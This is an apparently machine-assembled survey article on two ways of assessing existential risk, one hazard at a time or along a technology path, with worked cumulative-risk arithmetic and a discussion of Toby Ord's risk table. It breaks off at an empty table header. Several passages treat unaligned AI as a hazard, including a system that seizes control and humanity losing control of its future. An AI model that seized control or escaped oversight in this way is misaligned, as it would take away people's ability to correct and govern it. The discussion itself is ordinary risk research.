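# Hazard-based and trajectory-based assessment of existential risk from advanced technology

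## The two approaches and the terms they use

Existential risk is the chance of a catastrophe that causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the research on it concerns advanced technology, and researchers can assess this risk in two ways. In a hazard-based assessment, they ask how likely a particular threat, such as an engineered pandemic, is to end civilization this century, then ask the same about AI, nuclear war and other threats. In a trajectory-based assessment, they ask whether the next century of technological progress will make civilization safer or more dangerous, without having to decide first which technology would cause the harm.

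Hazard-based assessment means estimating existential risk one hazard at a time and then combining the estimates. Trajectory-based assessment means estimating how total existential risk changes as technology advances, and how the speed, order and direction of the advance affect that risk. Both are meant to estimate the probability that civilization avoids existential catastrophe.

### Catastrophes and hazards

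A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity could still recover, while an existential catastrophe is permanent. Proposed numerical thresholds for a global catastrophe vary considerably. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-risk office, lists three: 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of losses), a tenth of the world's population, and a quarter of it. By the highest estimate, the 1918 influenza killed 100 million people, or 5.4 percent of the world's population, which meets only the lowest threshold.

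No death toll short of extinction is enough to make a catastrophe existential, because a society might lose most of its people and rebuild. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) cite estimates of the smallest population that could sustain itself, ranging from 150 to 40,000 people. They also ask whether survivors would keep or recover agriculture, and later industry. Calling a collapse existential therefore requires forecasting what the survivors' descendants will achieve, perhaps over thousands of years.

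A hazard is a particular source of possible harm, such as an engineered pathogen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines it almost identically, as "a potential source of harm". How much harm follows also depends on vulnerability and exposure. Vulnerability is a weakness in a society that lets a hazard do serious damage, and exposure is the people and systems that the hazard can reach. For a new pathogen, hospitals without spare beds are a vulnerability, and everyone within a few flights of the outbreak is exposed. The disaster-law scholars Liu, Lauta and Maas define exposure more abstractly, as the interface between hazard and vulnerability (described in Beard and Torres, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, 2024). They add that small shocks have brought down societies that were already fragile, so the size of the hazard alone is a poor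 guide to the size of the disaster.

### From a hazard rate to a probability

A hazard rate, a term from survival statistics, is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. It is easily confused with a hazard, which is a thing in the world, such as a virus. A hazard rate can cover every hazard at once. A civilization that contains thirty hazards well could have a lower hazard rate than a careless one with a single hazard.

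Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent a month. Civilization survives January with probability 0.99, January and February with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and the whole year with probability 0.99¹², or about 0.886. The chance of catastrophe within the year is therefore about 11 percent. It is less than 12 percent because each month's 1 percent risk applies only if civilization has survived the previous months.

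Cutting the year into days or hours instead of months hardly changes the answer. As the slices shrink, the survival probability settles at *e* to the power −0.12, or 0.887, where 0.12 is the monthly rate added up over twelve months. That sum is the cumulative risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a paper in the economics of growth, give the general rule for a hazard rate that varies over time. Write H for the area under the curve of the hazard rate, from now until the date of interest. Then

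probability of survival = e^(−H), and probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H).

Cumulative risk and probability are nearly equal when the risk is small. For example, a cumulative risk of 0.02 is a probability of 1.98 percent. The difference grows with the risk, and cumulative risk can exceed 1. A cumulative risk of 1 means a 63 percent chance of catastrophe, and a cumulative risk of 3 means a 95 percent chance. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 1 in 6 for this century corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.18.

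If the hazard rate stays constant, cumulative risk (H) grows without limit, however low the rate is. At 1 in 10,000 a year, H reaches 1 after ten thousand years and keeps rising. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore count long-run survival as possible only if H stays finite over the whole future, which roughly requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero.

### Technology levels and the path through them

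In the same model, the hazard rate depends on the level of technology. A technology path is the sequence of technology levels a civilization passes through and the time it spends at each. A level includes everything people know how to do, both dangerous and protective. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a world where many people can engineer pathogens, but health services can also detect new diseases, develop vaccines and run quarantines. The next level may be more or less risky, depending on the balance between the dangerous and protective abilities.

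State risk builds up with the time spent at a given technology level. As long as many laboratories can make a dangerous pathogen, one of them might release it in any given year. Transition risk, which some papers call step risk, comes from moving to a new level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides of January 2025 give the example of building an AI whose impact is immediate and unknown. Once people have built it and survived, that particular risk is over, however long they stay at the new level.

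### One table, added up in two directions

A small example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of assessment relate. Civilization spends 20 years at technology stage one and 30 years at stage two, and faces two hazards, engineered pathogens and uncontrolled AI. At stage one, pathogens contribute 0.001 a year to the hazard rate, for a cumulative risk of 0.02 over the 20 years. At stage two they contribute 0.002 a year, for a cumulative risk of 0.06 over the 30 years. AI contributes 0.0005 a year at stage one and 0.005 a year at stage two.

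| Cumulative risk (invented numbers) | Stage one, 20 years | Stage two, 30 years | Total for the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Uncontrolled AI | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Total for the stage | 0.03 | 0.21 | **0.24** |

Hazard-based assessment adds along the rows, which gives 0.08 for pathogens and 0.16 for AI. Trajectory-based assessment adds down the columns, which gives 0.03 for stage one and 0.21 for stage two. Both total 0.24, so the probability of catastrophe over the fifty years is 1 − e^(−0.24), or about 21 percent.

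Cumulative risks have to be added before they are converted to probabilities. Converted separately, 0.08 becomes 7.7 percent and 0.16 becomes 14.8 percent. Their sum, 22.5 percent, is too high because it counts twice the futures in which both hazards would have been fatal.

If every cell is filled in, the two assessments must give the same total, just as a shop's takings are the same whether they are added up by product or by day. This assumes that each route to catastrophe belongs in exactly one row. A pathogen designed by an AI system could fit in more than one, so someone has to decide where to enter it.

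In practice, nobody has estimates for the table's individual cells. A hazard-based assessor estimates the row totals directly, usually by asking what is known about one danger and how bad it could get over a fixed period such as a century. Technology follows some path over that period, but the assessor rarely spells it out. A trajectory-based assessor works with the bottom row, which gives the total risk at each technology level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a hazard rate for each level and study what follows, and their basic model doesn't list causes.

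The two approaches can miss risk in different ways. An assessor who studies pathogens carefully but never considers AI will estimate a cumulative hazard of 0.08, or a probability of 7.7 percent. An assessor who correctly measures the total hazard rate at stage one, 0.0015 a year, and assumes it will hold for all fifty years will estimate 0.075, or 7.2 percent. Both miss about two thirds of the risk, the first by omitting AI and the second by omitting the later rise in the rate, and neither would find the mistake by doing the same work more carefully.

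The bottom row is also of little use to a health ministry, because a stage-two total of 0.21 doesn't show whether to spend on vaccines or on controlling AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that supporting vaccine research while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the speed of research across the board. The row totals don't show the effect of speed. If civilization passed through both stages in half the time at the same hazard rates, every entry in the table would halve, but a century-long estimate for each hazard can't show this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus mainly on speed in the December 2025 version of the paper, and conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero.

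### Two contrasts that look similar

Hazard-based and trajectory-based assessment can each cover both sudden and gradual disasters. Baum and colleagues contrast nuclear wars and pandemics, which do their damage quickly, with global warming and resource depletion, which take longer. A hazard list can include depletion, and a sudden plague can strike at any point on a technology path. Gradual catastrophes are harder to list as hazards, though, because a hazard rate presupposes a moment when the loss becomes final.

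The distinction between natural and human-made risks also doesn't line up with the division between the two approaches. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes put the existential hazard rate below 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than 1 in 8,000 over a century, and then leave natural causes out. A fuller model could include them, since technology affects those risks too. An asteroid is a natural hazard, but in an example that Sundaram and Mani take from earlier work, the outcome depends on whether anyone can prevent the impact and on how the food system copes with the dust. Jehn, Engler and colleagues, in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, note that some researchers now question the idea of a "natural" global catastrophe.

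### Names in the literature

The literature has no standard pair of names for the two approaches. Beard and Torres call sorting risks by their primary cause the "etiological approach", and also write of a "hazard-centric" perspective. Sundaram and Mani also use "hazard-centric", and describe the governance of these risks as "per-hazard". "Threat-based" means much the same thing. Terms for the trajectory-based approach are even less settled. The closest is "technology path", which refers to the object of study rather than the method.

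"Trajectory" itself has a wider sense. For Baum and colleagues it is the path civilization takes over the entire future in which it could continue to exist, and they sort such paths into four classes:

- status quo trajectories, in which civilization stays broadly as it is;
- catastrophe trajectories, in which one or more events do it significant harm;
- technological transformation trajectories, in which a radical breakthrough puts it on a different course;
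- astronomical trajectories, in which it expands beyond Earth.

The classes overlap, since a breakthrough could lead to a catastrophe or to expansion into space. Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last, if only because the Sun will make Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years. They plot each trajectory as civilization's overall size over time, including any recovery after a catastrophe. Trajectory-based assessment instead plots the hazard rate against the level of technology. A civilization may grow richer and more populous for decades while its hazard rate rises.

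### How the field began

The study of existential risk began with separate hazards. In the twentieth century physicists warned about nuclear weapons and biologists about pesticides and overpopulation, and in the 1980s atmospheric scientists described how soot from cities burning in a nuclear war could reach the stratosphere and lead to famine. Beard and Torres date the unified field to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who grouped such dangers together as existential risks. Bostrom and his early colleagues still sorted them by cause. From about 2014 researchers with backgrounds in disaster studies, earth science and public policy began to study vulnerability, exposure and how one failure sets off another. Jehn and colleagues count around 10 documents on existential risk in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023, many of them on subjects such as food security and governance that are not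 specific to one hazard.

Most of that broadening added detail to the rows of the table by explaining how a given hazard causes damage. Work on the columns has come largely from growth economics, though one precursor predates the field of existential risk studies. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, modelled population, consumption, environmental damage and technology together, and projected that existing trends would reach their limits within a hundred years.

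## Estimating risk one hazard at a time

In a hazard-based assessment, the assessor lists the hazards, sets a severity threshold and a time horizon, estimates how likely each hazard is to cross the threshold within that time, combines the estimates into a total, and ranks the hazards. Estimating the probabilities takes the most effort, but the choice of threshold and horizon can affect the result just as much as the estimates do.

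Supervolcanoes show the effect of the threshold. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report for the US government, puts the chance of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.67 percent over a century. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance that a supervolcano will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 0.01 percent. The two figures are compatible if about 1 supereruption in 67 would be existential. Comparing the first figure with another hazard's extinction risk would then overstate the danger from volcanoes by a factor of about 67.

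An estimate can also look higher because it covers a longer period. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30 percent or more. Aird (2020), who compiled a public database of such estimates, spreads Leslie's 30 percent evenly over the five centuries and gets 6.9 percent for each, less than half of Ord's total of 1 in 6 for one century.

### Counting past events

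*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024; first published in 2020) reviews 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. The simplest method it covers is to count past events and assume they will continue at the same rate. Assessors have done this for asteroids, supervolcanoes, solar storms and nuclear war. Ord's reasoning about natural extinction, outlined in *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*, also starts this way. Humans live in so many environments that probably only an event on the scale of a mass extinction could kill them all. Five such events have happened in the 540 million years since complex life developed, or about one in a million per century.

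A short record can miss a rare event. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4 percent chance of hitting Earth each year, a hundred-year record has about a two in three chance of containing no impact, and an assessor who counted only impacts would then estimate their frequency at zero. The catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo, whose work Beard and colleagues discuss, recommends counting near misses as well, since asteroids that passed close to Earth are evidence of how often one will hit. Long records make events that would have wiped out humanity's ancestors look rarer than they are, because if one had happened, nobody would be here to count it.

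Past rates can also be a poor guide to future risk. David Manheim, who studied estimates of natural pandemic risk, points out that air travel, megacities and factory farming may have made pandemics more likely than they were in the past. The virologist Ron Fouchier, by contrast, argues that old accident rates may be too high for laboratories today, because safety standards have generally risen.

### Extrapolating from small events to large ones

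For some hazards the record holds many small events and no catastrophic one. An assessor can then fit a curve to the small events and read off the rate of large ones. The usual choice is a power law, under which the rate of events that kill more than x people falls in proportion to x raised to a fixed negative power:

rate of events above x = (rate of events above x₀) × (x / x₀)^(−α).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that attacks killing more than 1,000 people happen once every ten years, and that an attack would have to kill 5 billion to threaten humanity's survival. The second death toll is 5 million times the first. An attack of that size happens about once every 22,000 years if α is 0.5, and about once every 490,000 years if α is 0.7. With 25 attacks on record, the statistical error on an estimate of α near 0.6 is about 0.12, so the data couldn't reliably distinguish 0.5 from 0.7.

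The choice of curve matters even more than the exponent. Studies of bioterrorism and solar flares have assumed power laws, while one study of influenza pandemics assumed an exponential distribution. Under a power law with α equal to 1, an event 100 times as deadly is 100 times as rare. Under an exponential distribution, the chance that an event exceeds 100 times the average is *e* to the power −100, which is effectively zero. Records of small events are seldom enough to determine which curve holds for events larger than any on record.

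The biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used a power law for deaths from biological weapons to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from biowarfare or bioterrorism at 1.9 in a million a year, or about 0.02 percent a century. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is about 3 percent a century, some 175 times as high. The gap may arise partly because Ord's category can include accidental releases, and partly because Ord is willing to assume that future biotechnology will differ from the past.

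### Multiplying along a chain

An event with no precedent may still have familiar steps leading up to it. The assessor estimates the probability of the first step, then the probability of each later step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities together. Beard and colleagues give the example of a pandemic that starts in a laboratory studying modified influenza viruses. First a worker catches the virus, then biosecurity measures fail to stop it spreading. Fouchier, who carried out such research, and the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, who opposed it, used this same simple model, yet their estimates differ by a factor of more than ten million. Agreeing on the steps did not bring the estimates closer together, but it did let critics see which inputs to dispute.

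Ord also uses two-step chains. Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI is a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, times a 20 percent chance that humanity then loses control of its future. For nuclear war, a 5 percent chance of a full-scale war times a 2 percent chance that it ends human potential gives 0.1 percent. A chain is easy to update. For example, raising the first step for AI to 90 percent and leaving the second unchanged gives 18 percent.

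Multiplying a group's median estimates for each step in a chain can give a misleading total, even when every expert reasons well. For example, three experts might estimate the probabilities of a two-step chain. The first gives 90 percent and 50 percent, the second 50 percent and 1 percent, and the third 10 percent and 20 percent. The medians for the two steps are 50 and 20 percent, which multiply to 10 percent. But the experts' own totals are 45, 0.5 and 2 percent, with a median of 2 percent. A survey that asks about each step separately can therefore report a risk five times as high as the median expert's own estimate.

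Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace a route on which an AI-related failure has serious effects, spreads, escapes intervention, becomes a catastrophe for civilization and defeats attempts at recovery. They argue that each step needs a separate argument, since evidence that AI can cause severe disruption doesn't show that nobody would survive it. They give no overall probability. Fault trees, a method from safety engineering, extend this kind of chain of events to several branching routes.

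### Asking experts

Where there is no historical record and no agreed chain of events, assessors rely on judgement. In the review, 45 percent of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument. Some people have little confidence in their own estimates. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that failures of AI alignment reduce the expected value of the future by about 10 percent, then called the figure "kind of a random number".

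Averaging many opinions helps if the respondents make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones because they fill in the survey at the same conference or have read one another's estimates. Structured expert elicitation adds rules about how the experts reason and confer. In the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, panel members first answer questions separately. A facilitator sends them an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Anyone with an extreme answer has to justify it, and members can revise their answers. The process runs for two or more rounds. The newer IDEA protocol drops Delphi's aim of consensus. The experts argue openly, and each then submits a final estimate anonymously.

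An unpublished exercise by Manheim illustrates how a good facilitator can help experts estimate risk. Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease how likely a natural disease was to kill a billion people, and they disputed that it could ever happen. Manheim then asked whether there was a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and what properties such a disease would need. The specialists then gave useful answers and agreed to a fair extent. One still thought it was impossible, but now gave a reason that others could examine, which was that public health measures would always be enough to prevent it.

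Structure can't supply knowledge that the panel lacks. Some methods give more weight to experts who do well on test questions, but nobody has a track record on existential catastrophes, and even the best performers in forecasting tournaments did much worse on events more than a year away. Panel members may also shift their answers towards the group's, and discussion can drive a divided panel further apart. When Beard and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had used Delphi to quantify existential risk.

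### How the methods compare

Beard and colleagues score each method from very low to high on four criteria, using their own informal judgement. Rigour is how well the method uses the little evidence available. The second criterion is how well it handles uncertainty, including whether it lets assessors state their confidence and correct their biases. Accessibility is whether a small research group could apply it, and utility is whether its results help people set policy and are easy to communicate.

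| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Past frequencies, power laws and simple chains | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
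| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted surveys | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, including Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The analytical arguments use almost no evidence about particular hazards. The best known is the doomsday argument, which infers how long humanity is likely to last from where people alive today fall in human history. Estimates from different versions range from a chance of extinction below 2.5 percent within 5,100 years to a 20 percent chance within a century. Bayesian networks are diagrams of linked causes and, unlike fault trees, can handle causes that depend on one another. The adapted models come from epidemiology, climate science and astronomy. Prediction markets are flawed for this purpose because they can never pay people who bet that humanity will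 go extinct.

No method does well on every criterion. The three strongest overall, Bayesian networks, adapted models and structured elicitation, are all hard for a small group to carry out. The methods that anyone can use score poorly on almost every other criterion, which helps to explain why so many published estimates are weak.

More worryingly, Beard and colleagues find that researchers often keep citing badly made estimates when better ones exist. For example, people who study existential risk widely cite a 1990 estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt, although it is higher than most others and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic. The reviewers blame much of the bad practice on concern for reputation, because authors look less credible when they admit uncertainty and are easier to criticize when they explain their reasoning.

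### Ord's table for the next century

Ord's 2020 table is the best-known attempt to cover the whole list, and Aird's database contains every entry in it. The right-hand column below converts each probability into a cumulative risk so that the rows can be added together.

| Hazard | Probability of existential catastrophe within 100 years | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.105 |
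| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 0.034 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 0.020 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
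| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.000000001 |
| **Total, if independent** | **17.8 percent** | **0.197** |

Ord puts the total at about 1 in 6, or 16.7 percent, slightly below the 17.8 percent that the rows give if the hazards are independent. Rounding could account for the difference, because Ord presents the entries only as orders of magnitude and lowering the AI entry from 10 percent to 8.7 percent would close the gap.

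Overlap between hazards would also lower the total. If every other hazard struck only in futures where AI would have been fatal anyway, the total would be 10 percent. At the other extreme, if each entry meant the chance that its hazard is the one that ends humanity's prospects, no future would belong to two rows and the entries would add up to 19.0 percent. Ord thinks that some hazards share causes, and estimates that guaranteeing no war between great powers would remove something like a tenth of all existential risk over the century. Such a war has no row of its own because it adds to the risk by making several of the other hazards worse.

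The uncertainty in a single row matters more than any of this. Ord writes that each entry could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI entry were 30 percent, the independent total would be 36 percent, and if it were 3.3 percent, the total would be 12 percent. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), doubts that a factor of three is wide enough. Aird also finds it unclear whether the 1 in 10 for AI covers only a system that seizes control, which is mostly what Ord writes about, or also deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power, which he mentions. Other people's estimates for AI in Aird's database run from 0.05 percent, for one route to catastrophe, to 50 percent. These estimates are less independent than they look, since many of the estimators had seen each other's numbers.

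The entries also assume that people will try to reduce the risks. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that Ord's 10 percent for AI already allows for a serious effort to make AI safe. Ord thinks total risk would be about twice as high without a serious response. For the estimates in their review, Beard and colleagues instead assume that people will keep reducing risk about as much as they did when each estimate was made. Two assessors who agree about how dangerous a technology is could therefore publish different numbers because one expects more precautions.

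Unlike the other rows, the row for unforeseen risks has no past events to count, no chain of steps whose probabilities can be multiplied, and no specialists to ask. Ord's "other" row at least covers named risks, including nanotechnology, permanent dystopia and microbes brought back from other planets. Yet the unforeseen row is 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics and 33 times the entry for nuclear war, and without it the total would fall from 17.8 to 15.0 percent. The estimate is a judgement about what technological progress will bring, which is the question a trajectory-based assessment starts from.

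### Lists in government and industry

Governments have adopted the format, though often without the probabilities. In 2022, the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment covering the next 30 years. As quoted in *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke 2024), the law defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as a risk of events severe enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization". This definition of existential risk is narrower than Ord's, which also includes permanent collapse and permanent dystopia.

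The RAND report by Willis and colleagues covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each, they describe the worst consequences, the likelihood where they can give one, the quality of the evidence and how the risk is likely to change over the next decade. The likelihoods take different forms. An asteroid about 3 kilometres across, large enough to cause global devastation, hits Earth roughly once every 10 million years. Warming of more than 4°C has a probability below 1 percent. Published estimates for a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 percent. For AI, the report describes the likelihood as "deeply uncertain" and gives no figure.

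Nobody could add these up, and the report's summary gives no combined total. One section is titled "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". Willis and colleagues plot the hazards by how far the damage would reach and how good the evidence is, rather than ranking them by size. They conclude that global catastrophic risk overall has been rising and will probably rise further in the coming decade. They name the rate and nature of technological change as one of four factors behind the changes.

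AI is a single row for RAND, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI divides it further. The code, which the EU published in 2025, lets AI companies show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, it lists four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
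- loss of control;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation.

The code also lists features to consider when selecting risks, such as whether the harm would spread quickly or be hard to reverse. It describes risk modelling as "specifying pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". This definition involves a chain of steps but doesn't require multiplying their probabilities. The companies' own safety frameworks generally test whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as skill at helping to make a biological weapon. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has a shorter list of agreed risk areas than the code, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour, but not manipulation.

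Charities still publish such lists too. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, included in a World Academy of Art and Science catalogue of risk reports, begins with climate change and the collapse of biodiversity.

### The case for working hazard by hazard

Specialists can check an estimate of the risk from a single hazard. Asteroids are the clearest success. Astronomers have worked out the paths of 95 percent of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports a resulting estimate of a 1 in 120,000 chance that one that size will hit Earth in the coming century. Even when specialists disagree, they can identify the source of the disagreement. One team of modellers estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Another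 team, which modelled a nuclear exchange separately, expects less soot to form and spread, and so milder effects on the climate. Better models of burning cities could narrow that disagreement, and building them doesn't require agreement about how dangerous AI is.

Each row is also easy to revise on its own. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judges that the risk from climate change is falling, because countries have made progress on emissions and scientists better understand how strongly the climate responds to them. He thinks the risk of nuclear war has risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. These two changes could cancel out in a single figure for total risk.

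This advantage is weakest where the estimated risk is largest. AI accounts for just over half of the cumulative risk in Ord's table, and Willis and colleagues find little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling on it. A volcanologist can use the geological record to correct a mistaken eruption rate, but there is no comparable record for loss of control over an AI system, so an expert who disputes that estimate can offer only their own judgment.

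A list also makes it possible to assign responsibility for each hazard. The emergency agency can plan evacuations for an asteroid or an eruption, and health authorities can speed up vaccine development. Under the EU code, companies must assess the risks of the models they build.

Countermeasures can be specific too. To reduce the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons, a company can check its customers' identities, watch for malicious use and protect its model from theft. Each measure blocks a particular step between the model's capability and the release of a pathogen. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that route only, and others may remain open.

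For each of the six hazards, Willis and colleagues list ways to prevent it, interrupt it, limit the damage and recover. For nuclear war, they list options ranging from arms reduction to stockpiles of food and medicine, but they know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption. Under recovery from an AI catastrophe, they write "not applicable", because the possible routes and outcomes are too uncertain to plan for.

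## What a list of hazards can miss

Adding up a list of hazards gives a reliable total only if four premises hold:

- the list includes nearly every serious hazard;
- assessors can study each hazard separately;
- the danger lies mainly in the hazard, and not in the society it strikes;
- a catastrophe is an event that happens at a particular moment.

Critics have challenged all four. An assessor can answer some of their objections by adding entries or probabilities to the list, but answering others requires a different kind of assessment.

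### Hazards that nobody has listed

Anyone who listed the technological threats to humanity in 1930 would have left out nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and would have had little reason to include AI. The most dangerous technologies of the coming century may also be ones nobody has invented yet. The post *civilizational vulnerabilities* describes Nick Bostrom's version of this worry, in which a discovery devastates a civilization that has limited power to police its members.

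Ord covers unforeseen human-made risks with a catch-all entry, and estimates them at 1 in 30 for the century. RAND's list of six hazards has no such entry, so it leaves these risks out.

A figure like 1 in 30 can be based partly on how often new hazards have appeared. Three have appeared in roughly the past century: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI. If three more appear in the next century, and each is as dangerous as nuclear war in Ord's table, together they add about 0.3 percent. If each is as dangerous as AI, they add 27 percent. The estimate depends almost entirely on how deadly new hazards are, but history provides little evidence about that and only a rough idea of how often they arrive.

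Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence too. If newly invented technologies had carried a constant risk of 1 in 30 a century since 1945, the chance of surviving the first eighty years would be 97 percent. At ten times that hazard rate, it would still be 76 percent, so eighty years of survival hardly helps us tell the two rates apart.

A third kind of evidence is the direction in which technology is developing, such as whether destructive abilities are becoming cheaper and how quickly people develop protections against them. An assessor who uses this evidence has begun a trajectory-based assessment, though the data are no better.

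Some critics think that lists already give speculation too much weight. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that researchers favour dangers for which they can tell a complete story and which nobody can yet rule out. Weighting such a danger by the value of the whole future makes the problem worse. They cite Bostrom's calculation that, given a 1 percent chance of 10⁵⁴ future lives, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion people. Cremer and Kemp suggest that a danger should pass a plausibility test before it receives much attention or money. A catch-all entry could hardly pass, because it describes no mechanism to judge.

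### Hazards that set each other off

Even a complete list of hazards could give the wrong total risk if the hazards interact. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, start from the "global system", the worldwide web of trade, infrastructure and institutions on which most people depend. Many of the most worrying hazards, such as nuclear weapons, come from within this system. Their framework has four parts, two of which are hazards and vulnerability.

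- Amplification is the process by which the damage grows beyond the direct impact. In 2021 a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade.
- Latent risk is created now but stays dormant until conditions change.

One example of latent risk is stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. While the spraying continues, it masks part of the warming from greenhouse gases. If it stops suddenly, the masked warming occurs quickly, an effect known as termination shock.

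A full cascade could begin with a severe solar storm that brings down electricity grids and halts the spraying that had been cooling the planet. Temperatures rise quickly, and harvests fail in a world that relies on a few staple grains from a few large exporting countries. Governments then restrict food exports, which usually pushes prices up further. If industrial society collapses, the survivors may struggle to rebuild it because earlier generations have burned most of the easily reached fossil fuels, though they could take metal from the ruins of cities. Small, isolated groups might also shrink until they could no longer cooperate well enough to survive.

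A list might show none of this. Its entries for solar storms and climate change look small, because a storm kills few people directly and the spraying keeps temperatures down. Aerosol injection may have no entry, since it is meant as a remedy.

The standard reply is that assessors can use conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 2 percent chance this century of a solar storm severe enough to stop any spraying for years. In a world without spraying, 0.1 percent of such storms lead to global collapse, so the risk is 0.002 percent. In a world that depends on spraying, 30 percent do, so the risk is 0.6 percent. If there is a 40 percent chance that the world will depend on spraying when the storm comes, the entry for solar storms should be about 0.24 percent. That is 120 times the figure for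 a world without spraying, but a list of hazards can still include it as an ordinary entry.

The reply is right in principle, since probability theory doesn't require hazards to be independent, but it calls for too many estimates. The 11 rows in Ord's table make 55 pairs and 165 groups of three, most of which have no record of past cases. Arnscheidt and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental, because nobody can know all the connections in the global system or list all the possible outcomes. They also concede that their own framework, which still treats risk as hazards that occur with some probability, is poorly suited to hazards that trigger one another or develop slowly. They keep the language of risk because it lets researchers speak clearly about the worst outcomes.

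Ord represents some interactions with what he calls risk factors, which make existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. An assessor can measure a risk factor by comparing current total risk with what total risk would be if the factor were absent. War between great powers is the main example. Ord attributes a tenth of total risk to it, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is five times the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and every natural hazard in the table.

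Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can separate direct risks from risk factors. They point out that economists struggle to forecast output even a year ahead, and that whether a single global catastrophe could change humanity's long-term course remains an open question. They also note that researchers usually class AI as a direct risk, although the account of how it would cause extinction is incomplete. Their criticism applies most strongly to Ord's decision to prioritize direct risks. Comparing total risk with and without a factor doesn't depend on that ranking, and an assessor could do it for AI or climate change as easily as for war.

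### Weaknesses in the society that is struck

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object that research on existential risk has concentrated on spectacular hazards. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

The formula is a way of organizing research, since nobody has a scale for measuring the three terms.

Liu and his co-authors sort vulnerabilities and exposures into four types by how responsible people are for them. Three of the types correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention.

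| Type | Example of a vulnerability | Example of an exposure |
|---|---|---|
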